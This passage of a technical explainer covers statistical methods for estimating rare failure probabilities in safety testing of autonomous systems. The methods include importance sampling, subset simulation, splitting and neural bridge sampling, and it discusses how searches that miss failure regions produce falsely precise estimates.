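2. For each run, divide its value in the formula above by its density under q to get a training weight.
3. Replace the old run with the new one with probability w(new)/w(old), or always if the new weight is higher.
4. Adjust the networks so that q gives a higher probability to the disturbances in the updated set.

With the sharp boundary, all safe runs would have zero training weight, so the set could not move towards failure. The relaxation affects only the training. The estimate of μ uses the ordinary weights and the runs from every round, and it counts only true failures.

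Delecki and colleagues compared four methods on four test systems: an inverted pendulum that random torques can tip over, a car at a crosswalk, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. They ran ten trials of 50,000 runs for each method. The table gives the average error size as a percentage of a reference value from 10 million plain runs.

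| | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft collision | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps × disturbances per step | 20 × 1 | 100 × 5 | 40 × 1 | 200 × 6 |
| Reference μ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

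The reference values have errors of 4% to 7%, so the smallest errors in the last row are about as small as this comparison could detect. Judging by the spread between trials, plain Monte Carlo would have needed roughly 12 times as many runs to reach the same precision on the aircraft system, 20 to 30 times as many on the crosswalk and the F-16, and 280 times as many on the pendulum. Unlike the highway figures, these multiples include training runs.

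The gain comes from letting the learned proposal depend on the system's state. On the pendulum, the proposal pushes in whichever direction the pendulum is already leaning. On the F-16, it increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft begins to pull up, which delays the manoeuvre. A proposal that ignores the state has to spread such errors over the whole flight.

The cross-entropy proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction and so missed falls in the other. Its estimates were 54% too low, yet they varied by only about 5% between trials. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports a similar bias in another method based on cross-entropy. That bias grew as failures became rarer or the number of samples decreased.

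All four reference probabilities are above 10⁻⁵ because plain sampling had to check the answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work at 10⁻⁹. Other researchers have adapted the idea to other systems. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a reversible neural network to turn simple random numbers into simulator inputs, and skews those numbers rather than the inputs. It tests this on a robot, a car and an F-16. Yang and colleagues use a modified language model as the proposal for the original one, so the proposal for each token depends on the preceding text.

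### Fitting a model of where the system fails

The methods so far require a danger score, but some tests record only whether the system failed. A test of an image-recognition system, for example, may record only whether it found the runway. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) handles this case with a Gaussian-process surrogate. The surrogate predicts the chance of failure at any input from the results at nearby inputs, and it also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

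In every round, the algorithm picks three new inputs to test, each by a different rule:

- Exploration picks the input where the surrogate is most uncertain, with some preference for inputs that are likely under p.
- Boundary refinement picks an input where the surrogate puts the edge of a failure region. At first it prefers likely inputs here too, but this preference fades.
- Failure sampling draws an input from the predicted failure regions, mostly in proportion to p.

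The tester runs the real system on these inputs and refits the surrogate. At the end, the surrogate classifies every point on a fine grid as safe or failing, so the real system doesn't have to run on the whole grid. The estimate of μ is the share of p's probability on the points classified as failing. For two input variables, Moss and colleagues used a grid of 500 × 500 points.

On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's errors after 999 runs were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. Choosing the 999 inputs uniformly at random, with the same surrogate, gave errors of 26%, 17% and 5%. Exploration was essential on a problem with two square failure regions and only 90 runs. All three rules together gave an error of 3.6% and exploration alone gave 4.4%, but boundary refinement alone gave 94%.

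The main application was a neural network that detects runways in camera images during a landing. A flight simulator produced the images from two inputs, the distance to the runway (up to 4 nautical miles) and the angle of the approach. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo sampling would have produced about six misses. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ and changed little after about 400 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 17,000 runs for a relative error of 10%.

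The runway detector's failure probability had no reference value, so the accuracy of that estimate is unknown. Because the final calculation uses the surrogate, the estimate is only as accurate as the surrogate's map of the failure regions. A small failure region between the tested inputs would count as safe, and adding grid points would not reveal it. Moss and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, but that holds only for the surrogate's failure set, not the system's. They stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approach angles and distances.

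The method also relies on few inputs. With six inputs, a grid of 500 points per input would have 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points, and the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. The method suits a test with a few parameters and an expensive simulator, but not a run with hundreds of separate sensor errors.

A surrogate can handle more inputs if the tester uses it only to choose the proposal and then runs the real system on samples from that proposal. Errors in the surrogate then usually make the estimate less precise rather than biasing it directly, provided that q still covers every failure. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a method that trains a neural network to separate failing inputs from safe ones, finds the most likely failures that the network predicts, and centres a Gaussian on each. To reach a relative error of 10%, the method needed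 43 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo in a driving test and over 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) describes a method that improves the surrogate only in the areas that the current proposal samples, so the tester does not waste runs of the real system on parts of the input space that hardly affect μ.

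## Can the probability be estimated in stages, without weights?

Splitting methods use danger thresholds as the cross-entropy method does, but instead of fitting a proposal they keep the most dangerous runs, make varied copies of them, and count how many copies pass the next threshold. If each threshold lets through a tenth of the runs that passed the one before, and the sixth threshold is failure itself, then μ is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In general, with F₁ to Fₘ as the sets of runs beyond each threshold and Fₘ as the failure set,

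μ = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

None of these factors is small, so a moderate number of runs is enough to estimate each one.

### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the best-known version in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), for structures such as tall buildings in earthquakes. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, sets out the algorithm:

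1. Draw n runs from p.
2. Rank them by danger and set a threshold that only a fraction ρ passes, usually a tenth.
3. Use each surviving run as the seed of a chain of new runs, all beyond the threshold, until there are n runs again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a fraction ρ of the runs fail. After L thresholds, the estimate is ρᴸ times the share of runs that fail.

Step 3 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces new samples from a distribution by making repeated random changes to old ones. The algorithm changes each disturbance slightly and keeps the new value with probability p(new)/p(old), or always if the new value is more likely. It then runs the system with the resulting disturbances. If the result falls short of the threshold, the algorithm discards the new run and counts the old one again. Together, these two checks keep the samples distributed according to p, restricted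 to runs that reach the threshold.

For the single Gaussian disturbance that causes failure at 4 or above, setting ρ = 0.1 gives thresholds near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. If a chain is at 3.3 and the threshold is 3.09, the algorithm accepts a proposed change to 3.5 with probability 0.51. If a proposed change to 2.9 passes the density check, the algorithm still rejects it because it is below the threshold, and counts 3.3 again. About 32% of the runs beyond 3.72 fail, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true μ.

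### What the stages cost

For μ = 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 samples per level, the algorithm starts with 1,000 runs from p. Each of the five later levels reuses 100 seeds and adds 900 runs, so the total is 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the samples were independent, each of the six factors would have a squared relative error of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. Squared relative errors roughly add when the factors are multiplied, so the estimate would have a relative error of √(6 × 0.009), or 23%. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 18.5 million runs to reach the same error. A failure a thousand times rarer would take 2,700 more runs and have a relative error of 28%.

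The samples are not independent, however, because each run in a chain is a modified copy of the one before. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) gives the usual correction, which multiplies a level's squared error by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation within chains. For chains of ten runs, γ is 0 if the runs are independent and 9 if all ten are identical, in which case 1,000 samples are only as informative as 100 independent ones. With γ = 3 at the five later levels, the error rises from 23% to 43%.

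Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015) report in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation* that even the corrected error estimate tends to be too low, because it treats the levels as independent although each level's samples are generated from survivors of the previous one. In an example by Zuev, 9,100 runs gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high. That is about twice the error expected from independent samples, but a single estimate is weak evidence.

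The size of the changes also matters, because small changes produce near-copies and large ones mostly fall short of the threshold, leaving the chain where it was. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, recommend adjusting the size until the algorithm accepts 30% to 50% of new runs. They also found that keeping 10% to 30% of runs at each threshold works about equally well. By their formula, keeping only 1% would nearly triple the variance for the same number of runs.

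### Splitting a drive partway through

If disturbances arrive step by step, a tester can copy a run when it crosses a threshold and continue each copy with fresh disturbances from p. The simulator must be able to save and restore its state, but the method does not require a Markov chain. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) notes that the estimate is right on average if the thresholds are fixed in advance. The method would not work in O'Kelly's highway test, because the simulator draws the skewed disturbances at the start and every copy would end the same way.

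In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) apply adaptive splitting to simulated drives in which a car has four seconds to change lanes around an obstacle. The disturbances are perception errors, drawn from a statistical model of how a real lidar detector misses or misplaces vehicles. Failure means breaking a traffic rule, which they write in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always keep a safe distance". A monitor computes a danger score that measures how close the car has come to breaking the rule. The algorithm needs this score at every step to find where a drive crossed a threshold, so the monitor stores intermediate results and updates them with each new state instead of re-evaluating the whole drive so far.

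Each test began with 250 runs and replaced the 25 safest at every stage, so each factor in the product was 0.9. The table gives average estimates and, for splitting, the reported margins.

| Traffic rule | 100,000 plain runs | Splitting | 250 plain runs | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | (8.8 ± 6.2) × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | (1.5 ± 2.1) × 10⁻³ | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² |
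| Do not hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | (4.7 ± 3.4) × 10⁻³ | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Do not pass faster traffic lanes on the right | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | (3.5 ± 18) × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |

Splitting came within about a third of the reference value for three rules. For the rarest violation, its average estimate was seven times the reference value, but that reference value is based on only about five violations. The cross-entropy estimates were useless. For the rule about holding up traffic, the learned proposal produced more and more violations while the estimate kept falling, which suggests that the proposal had become concentrated on a few very unlikely violations.

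The comparison with 250 plain runs unfairly favors splitting, because splitting also has to simulate the replacement runs. Reaching a probability of 2.0 × 10⁻³ takes about 59 stages, or roughly 1,700 runs, most of them partial. That many plain runs would give a relative error of about 54%, while the margin for splitting on the braking rule is 140% of the estimate. Splitting may therefore have no advantage for violations this common. It was also sensitive to the number of runs replaced per stage. When that number was poorly chosen, all runs often ended up with the same score on the rarest rule, so there was no higher-risk run to copy.

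### Neural bridge sampling

A threshold treats a run that just misses it the same as one that was never in danger. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a gradual penalty instead. Let s(x) be a run's shortfall, the amount by which its danger score falls short of failure, with s = 0 for a failing run. Stage k samples runs in proportion to

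p(x) × exp(−βₖ s(x)).

At the start β is 0, which gives p. As β rises from stage to stage, safe runs become rarer in the sample. Let Zₖ be the normalising constant, the total of this expression over all possible runs. Z₀ is 1, and after K stages

μ = (Z₁/Z₀) × (Z₂/Z₁) × … × (share of runs that fail at stage K).

For example, suppose 1% of runs fail, 9% have a shortfall of 1 and 90% have a shortfall of 2. With β = 2.3, the penalty multiplies these groups by 1, 0.1 and 0.01, leaving 0.010, 0.009 and 0.009. Z₁ is their sum, 0.028. Failures now make up 36% of the samples, and 0.028 × 0.36 gives the original 1%.

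The tester doesn't know these constants, so bridge sampling estimates each ratio from the samples on both sides of it. If β increases by Δ, then

Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ ≈ (average of exp(−Δs/2) over the old samples) / (average of exp(Δs/2) over the new samples).

In the example this is 0.128/4.59, or 0.028 again. The exponentials are a kind of weight, but they compare neighbouring stages rather than p with a distant proposal, so they stay moderate as long as the stages overlap.

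The Markov chains in this method also follow the gradient of the danger score, so they move towards failure faster than they would through random changes alone. The "neural" part is a reversible neural network that reshapes each stage's samples to resemble a standard Gaussian. This makes the samples easier to vary and increases the overlap between stages.

Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator evaluations depending on the test. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error.

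| Test | μ | Plain | Splitting | Bridge, no network | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with two failure regions | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing driver 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing driver 2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

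The mountain car has to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that its controller succeeds when the car starts from rest, but a small random starting speed makes it fail about once in 60,000 runs. The failures form an irregular region that the chains explore slowly, and splitting did worse than plain sampling on this problem. The rockets have to land within 15 metres of a target in gusty wind described by 100 random numbers. To match the accuracy of neural bridge sampling, plain sampling would need about 110 times as many runs on Rocket 1 but fewer than three times as many on the mountain car.

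The racing drivers are two neural-network systems with almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but their probabilities of a disastrous score differ by a factor of 2.6. The errors for these two systems measure only the variation between trials, because the reference values came from just 2 million plain runs. The racing simulator did not provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues took them from a surrogate.

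### How an early threshold can eliminate the main branch

All these methods need a graded danger score that rises as a run gets closer to failure. If a simulator reports only "crash" or "no crash", all the safe runs get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. For language models, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the answer as one such score.

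The ideal score for splitting partway through a run is g, the probability of eventual failure, which also defines the ideal proposal. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) found that the variance stayed close to its theoretical ideal with this score but could be higher with simpler ones. Since g is rarely known, testers have to use a substitute, which can misdirect the search.

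Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed an example of a system with two standard Gaussian disturbances, a and b, that fails if a reaches 4 or b reaches 5. The failure probability μ is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and failures through a make up 99% of it. Each disturbance has a safety margin that reaches zero at failure, and a run's danger depends on the smaller margin. The margin for a shrinks slowly as a rises to 3.5, then ten times as fast. The margin for b shrinks quickly as b rises to 2, then a tenth as fast.

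The thresholds can be calculated exactly:

| Share of all runs beyond the threshold | a must reach | or b must reach | Share of these runs that qualify through a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.65 | 1.62 | 49% |
| 1% | 3.73 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 3.89 | 3.89 | 50% |
| Failure | 4 | 5 | 99% |

At the second threshold, only 1% of the surviving runs are on the branch that leads to nearly all the failures. Kinnear and DiazDelaO used 500 samples per level and kept 50, so on average less than one survivor was on that branch. In 77 of their 100 trials, the algorithm never reached the main part of the failure set. An estimate based on b alone is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or 110 times too low. The average of all 100 estimates was roughly right, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, but hardly any single estimate was close. That average implies that the other 23 estimates averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times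 too high.

The result depends on how the score behaves well before failure. If the margins were 4 − a and 5 − b, the failure set would be the same, but at least 90% of the survivors would be on the main branch at every threshold. An importance-sampling estimate with a fixed proposal would not change, because it uses only whether each run failed.

Losing a branch biases the estimate only if that branch would later have advanced at a different rate from the others. In another example, Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on a system with four identical failure regions, and only nine trials found all four. Runs in identical regions have the same chance of passing each threshold, so the survivors still give the right factors, despite Breitung's warning that missing regions could make the estimate too low. But the tester doesn't learn about the ways to fail in the missed regions.

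A tester can look for this problem by recording which original run each survivor descends from. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) reports a case with two routes to the rare event in which all 20 final copies came from just two ancestors. Using more samples per level helps. With 5,000 per level in the two-branch example, about five survivors would be on the main branch at the second threshold. Kinnear and DiazDelaO instead divide the samples into groups and run subset simulation separately in each. To decide whether two samples belong together, they test the point halfway between them. If it is less dangerous than both, the samples probably lie on different branches. This gave smaller errors than the standard method for the same number of runs.

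### Choosing between stages and weights

Staged estimation can handle many disturbances because it needs no proposal family and avoids long products of likelihood ratios, which can become uneven. Zuev tested it on a sum of 1,000 Gaussian disturbances with 3,000 samples per level, and the average of 100 estimates nearly equaled the exact probability.

When a good proposal is available, sampling from it is more accurate than subset simulation. In the example with a single disturbance, where the system fails at 4 or above, subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level takes 4,600 runs and has an error of about 20% even if the samples are independent. With the same number of runs, the cross-entropy method could use 3,000 for its three rounds and 1,600 for the final estimate, which would have an error of about 5%. Draws from a frozen proposal are also independent, so the tester can run them all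 in parallel, add more later and calculate a standard error directly. In subset simulation, the tester has to finish each level before starting the next.

The two approaches can also be combined. The failing runs at the end of a staged search are distributed roughly like the ideal proposal q*, so they can serve as the pilot runs for a two-stage importance-sampling estimate. Sinha and colleagues suggest using their trained networks as importance-sampling proposals. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* sets thresholds as in subset simulation but draws the runs at each level from several weighted proposals. If the staged search has lost a branch, though, a proposal fitted to its failing runs will rarely sample that branch either.

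## What happens when the search misses a failure region?

A proposal built from a search mostly samples the failure regions that the search found. If the search missed one, the estimate usually leaves out that region's probability, and the standard error doesn't reflect the omission. This happened with the cross-entropy estimates for the pendulum, which missed falls in one direction.

### Why searches concentrate

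Suppose a system has one standard Gaussian disturbance X and fails when X is at least 4 or at most −3.8. Searches tend to converge on only one of these two regions.

The first is the reward, which in adaptive stress testing scores a failing run by its log density. The density at −3.8 is 2.2 times the density at 4, so a perfect search returns −3.8 and gets no extra reward for also finding that 4 fails. An imperfect search that finds 4 first may stay there, because a slightly smaller value is safe and a slightly larger one is less likely, so both score worse.

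Adaptive methods also use information only from the regions they sample. If the current proposal in the cross-entropy method is N(4,1), the lowest of 1,000 draws is typically around 0.8. All the failing draws are then above 4, and the method moves the mean to 4.23. Later rounds cannot correct this because they sample even less on the left.

Even when the tester has failures from both sides, a simple family of proposals may not include a good one. Among Gaussians with standard deviation 1, the best fit to the ideal proposal q* has mean −1.52, in the safe gap between the two regions. Only about 1% of its draws fail, nearly all on the left. The resulting estimate has a relative variance of about 6 million per run, over 600 times that of plain Monte Carlo. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.8 would reach both sides, but the tester needs samples from both sides to find that out.

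Arief and colleagues similarly suggest that the cross-entropy method may miss regions because its family of proposals is too simple or its parameters have not converged. They suggest that splitting methods may miss regions because their Markov chains move too slowly through the dangerous runs.

### Two failure regions and one proposal

The right-hand region has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the left-hand region 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, so μ is 1.04 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the tester has found only the right-hand region and samples from N(4,1), which worked well when that region was the only one.

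With 1,000 runs, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the true value. The standard error calculated from the sample is about 6.7% of the estimate, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is 34 standard errors above the estimate. More runs only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. With a million runs, the calculated standard error falls to 0.2% of the estimate, and the true value is more than 1,000 standard errors away.

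| | Right region (X ≥ 4) | Left region (X ≤ −3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under p | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Share of μ | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that a run from N(4,1) lands there | 50% | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Average weight of a run that lands there | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |

In each column, the chance of landing in the region times the average weight gives the region's probability under p, so the likelihood ratios are correct on both sides. But with the skewed proposal, the tester would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ runs to expect one in the left-hand region. Plain Monte Carlo would reach it after about 14,000 runs on average, so the skewed proposal is far worse at finding this region.

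### Right on average, too low in practice

N(4,1) is positive everywhere, so the estimator is unbiased. A test of 1,000 runs has two kinds of outcome:

- With probability 1 − 3.1 × 10⁻¹², no run lands in the left-hand region, and the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.
- With probability 3.1 × 10⁻¹², one run does, and the estimate is about 23 million.

The second outcome adds 3.1 × 10⁻¹² × 23 million = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ to the average, exactly the probability that is otherwise missing. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, including these extremely rare ones. A tester who repeated the whole 1,000-run test every second would wait about 10,000 years for one of them, and would then get an estimate above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

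The sample variance is misleading for the same reason. The true relative variance is 4.8 × 10¹⁴ per run, and almost all of it comes from runs in the left-hand region. A sample without such runs gives an estimate of about 4.5.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) describes how an estimator with too small a sample in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event, the part of the failure set that the proposal can reach with that many runs. In the example, a million runs from N(4,1) typically reach down to about −0.8, a billion to about −2.1 and a trillion to about −3.1, so none of these samples includes a failure on the left.

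Their theorem concerns averages of many independent disturbances, with a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of disturbances. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate then approaches the probability of the reachable part. More runs can only enlarge that part, so an estimate from a poor proposal starts too low and rises towards the true probability. Choi and Glynn warn against stopping a test as soon as the sample relative variance is small, because it can be small only until the sample includes the rare runs that account for most of the true variance.

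### Dominating points

To say which parts of the failure set a proposal has to cover, researchers use dominating points. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018), in *Designing Importance Samplers to Simulate Machine Learning Predictors via Optimization*, give a definition for independent standard Gaussian disturbances that also serves as a search procedure:

1. Find the failure a that is nearest to the origin, which is the most likely failure.
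2. Draw a flat boundary through a, at right angles to the line from the origin. A failure x lies on or beyond this boundary if a·(x − a) ≥ 0.
3. If any failures lie on the near side of every boundary drawn so far, find the nearest of them and draw a boundary through it too.
4. Repeat until no failures remain on the near side of all the boundaries.

The points found this way are the dominating points. In the two-region example, the first is −3.8. Failures at 4 and above do not lie beyond that point's boundary, so the second dominating point is 4.

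The boundaries matter because they limit the weights. If the tester centres a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 on a, the weight of a sample is

w(x) = exp(−a·x + |a|²/2).

For any failure beyond a's boundary, a·x is at least |a|², so the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2). With a = 4, that is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Failures on the other side of the boundary have no such limit, and one at x = −3.8 has a weight of 1.2 × 10¹⁰.

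The number of dominating points can differ from the number of failure regions. Two separate regions need only one dominating point if both lie beyond the same boundary. A single region that surrounds the origin, such as all points at distance 4 or more from it, has infinitely many, because each boundary touches the sphere of radius 4 at only one point.

Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on a small neural network with two inputs, where failure meant an output of at least 8. The failure set had two separate parts, and the search found a dominating point in each, at distances of about 4.2 and 5.5 from the origin. The density at the second point is about 700 times lower than at the first, so the second region probably contributes very little to μ. They could confirm that no other failures remained because they wrote the network's equations into the optimisation problem, which a tester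 who can only run the system cannot do.

### The under-estimation theorem

Large deviation theory approximates a rare event's probability from its most likely path, which suggests centring the proposal there. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that this can fail. In some of their examples, the estimator's variance shrinks more slowly than plain sampling's as the event becomes rarer. In others, the variance grows or is infinite. The rare event can typically happen in more than one way in these examples, and Glasserman and Wang's improved estimators give explicit weight to the less likely paths.

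An estimator with a large variance would be a smaller problem if the tester could see that the variance was large. Arief and colleagues prove that the tester may not see it. Let the system fail when a standard Gaussian X is at least γ or at most −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and let the tester sample from N(γ,1). Their theorem describes what happens as γ grows and failures become rarer:

- The average squared contribution of a run, divided by μ², grows exponentially.
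- If the number of runs n grows only as a power of γ, the estimate concentrates around P(X ≥ γ), the probability of the right-hand region alone. The chance that it differs from this value by more than a fraction ε is at most of order γ/(nε²).
- The same ratio calculated from the sample stays below a limit that grows only in proportion to γ, except with a probability of the same order.

So the estimate settles on a value that is too low but looks precise from the sample. If k is below 1, the problem gets worse for rarer failures because the missed region holds a growing share of μ. In the example above, where γ = 4 and k = 0.95, the estimate is typically 30% of the true probability. With γ = 8 and the same k, sampling from N(8,1) typically gives 4%.

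### When missing a region does little harm

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), four of whom also worked on this theorem, argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that the usual concern about missed regions can be excessive. They point out that a missed region can greatly inflate the estimator's variance and still leave the estimate accurate at any realistic sample size.

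The table shows how, using different positions for the left-hand region in the example. The proposal is always N(4,1), and the third column gives the value that estimates cluster around for any feasible number of runs.

| Left region starts at | Its share of μ | Typical estimate as a share of μ | True relative variance per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.8 | 70% | 30% | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| −4 | 50% | 50% | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
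| −5 | 0.9% | 99% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| −6 | 0.003% | almost 100% | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| −8 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ % | almost 100% | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| −12 | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ % | almost 100% | 10 |

The variance does not show how much of μ the search has missed. It is higher when the missed left-hand region starts at −5 and contains less than 1% of μ than when it starts at −3.8 and contains 70%. The missed region dominates the variance until it starts at about −12, three times as far out as the right-hand region. This is why the theorem requires k to be below 3.

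In the −5 case, 1,000 runs from N(4,1) usually give an estimate within about 15% of the truth, while 1,000 plain Monte Carlo runs give an estimate of zero 97% of the time. Yet a tester who chose between the methods by variance would pick plain Monte Carlo, whose relative variance of about 31,000 is much the lower of the two. Choi and Glynn make the same point with their own two-sided example and argue that the better estimator depends on the computing budget and the accuracy required.

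Bai and colleagues tested their argument on one of Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples. It sums m independent terms, each a Gaussian with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 minus an exponential with mean 1. The rare event is that the average of the terms is at least 1.5 or at most −1.5. One estimator uses a proposal aimed only at the upper tail, the more likely one. The other estimates the two tails separately and adds the results. The table gives estimates from 10,000 samples, with 95% margins.

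| Terms in the sum | Proposal for the upper tail only | Separate proposals for both tails | Lower tail's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (8.22 ± 0.26) × 10⁻³ | (8.29 ± 0.26) × 10⁻³ | 0.008 |
| 30 | (1.60 ± 0.07) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.60 ± 0.07) × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 | (3.77 ± 0.18) × 10⁻⁸ | (3.77 ± 0.18) × 10⁻⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | (1.34 ± 0.08) × 10⁻¹⁴ | (1.34 ± 0.08) × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

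The estimates are practically the same, although the first estimator's variance grows without limit as the sum gets longer. For 100 terms, its relative variance is roughly 10⁶⁵ per run, compared with about 10¹⁴ for plain Monte Carlo. This variance comes from runs that land in the lower tail, and none of ten million further samples from the upper-tail proposal landed there.

The estimates match closely partly because both estimators appear to use the same samples for the upper tail. At ten terms they differ by 0.07 × 10⁻³, which is the lower tail's probability. The last column is therefore stronger evidence than the close match, because it shows that the upper-tail proposal leaves out less than 1% of the probability in every row.

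Their second experiment is a random walk of ten Gaussian steps that fails if it reaches a set level. It has ten dominating points, one for each step at which the walk could be at or above that level. For the version with the rarest failure, a proposal centred on the most likely failure gave a probability of (9.15 ± 0.52) × 10⁻⁸, and a mixture centred on all ten points gave (9.23 ± 1.12) × 10⁻⁸. Covering every point roughly doubled the margin of error without noticeably changing the estimate.

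About 15% of the failure probability in this version lies outside the boundary of the most likely failure, but the first estimate was not 15% too low. Failures at neighbouring steps are close together, so about 0.4% of runs from the simpler proposal, or roughly 40 of 10,000, still landed in the region containing that 15%, and their weights accounted for it. A region can therefore receive enough samples without its own component in the proposal.

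In the third experiment, Bai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all 784 pixels of an image of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a small neural network would misclassify it. Their search took a week to find the first 100 dominating points, and they stopped it there. They are concerned with problems like this one, where finding every dominating point is impractical. Proposals with 1 to 41 points gave nearly the same estimates. The results agreed with those from ten million plain samples where misclassification was common enough to check that way.

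### Probabilistic efficiency

The traditional standard, asymptotic efficiency, requires the relative variance to grow more slowly than any power of 1/μ as failures become rarer. By Chebyshev's inequality, a small variance makes large errors unlikely, but large errors can also be unlikely when the variance is very large. Bai and colleagues therefore define a standard directly in terms of the errors.

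For a tolerance ε, such as 5%, let δ be the smallest number for which

P(|μ̂ − μ| > δμ) ≤ ε.

In words, the estimate is within a fraction δ of the truth with probability at least 1 − ε. An estimator is strongly probabilistically efficient if, for every ε, δ shrinks to zero as failures become rarer, while the number of runs grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if δ merely stays below some value less than 1, so the estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

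The limit on the number of runs is essential because, with enough runs, some would land in the missed region and their huge weights would make the estimate unreliable. The confidence intervals that Bai and colleagues derive are subject to the same limit.

Their main theorem is that a proposal centred on the most likely failure alone is strongly probabilistically efficient under standard assumptions, including a finite number of dominating points and probabilities that shrink exponentially as failures become rarer. If several dominating points tie for most likely, the proposal has to include all of them.

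However, the theorem describes a limit, and a real system has one particular μ. In the two-region example, the most likely failure is −3.8, so the theorem's proposal is N(−3.8,1). It misses the right-hand region and gives an estimate about 30% too low. With γ = 8, the corresponding estimate would be only 4% too low, and the error keeps shrinking as γ grows.

Bai and colleagues present their standard as a complement to the variance-based ones, for problems in which finding all the dominating points is infeasible. When a tester can find them all, they consider it safer to use a variance-based standard. They also warn of under-estimation and call for diagnostics that detect when a sample is too large for their assumption to hold.

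### The share of probability that the tester cannot see

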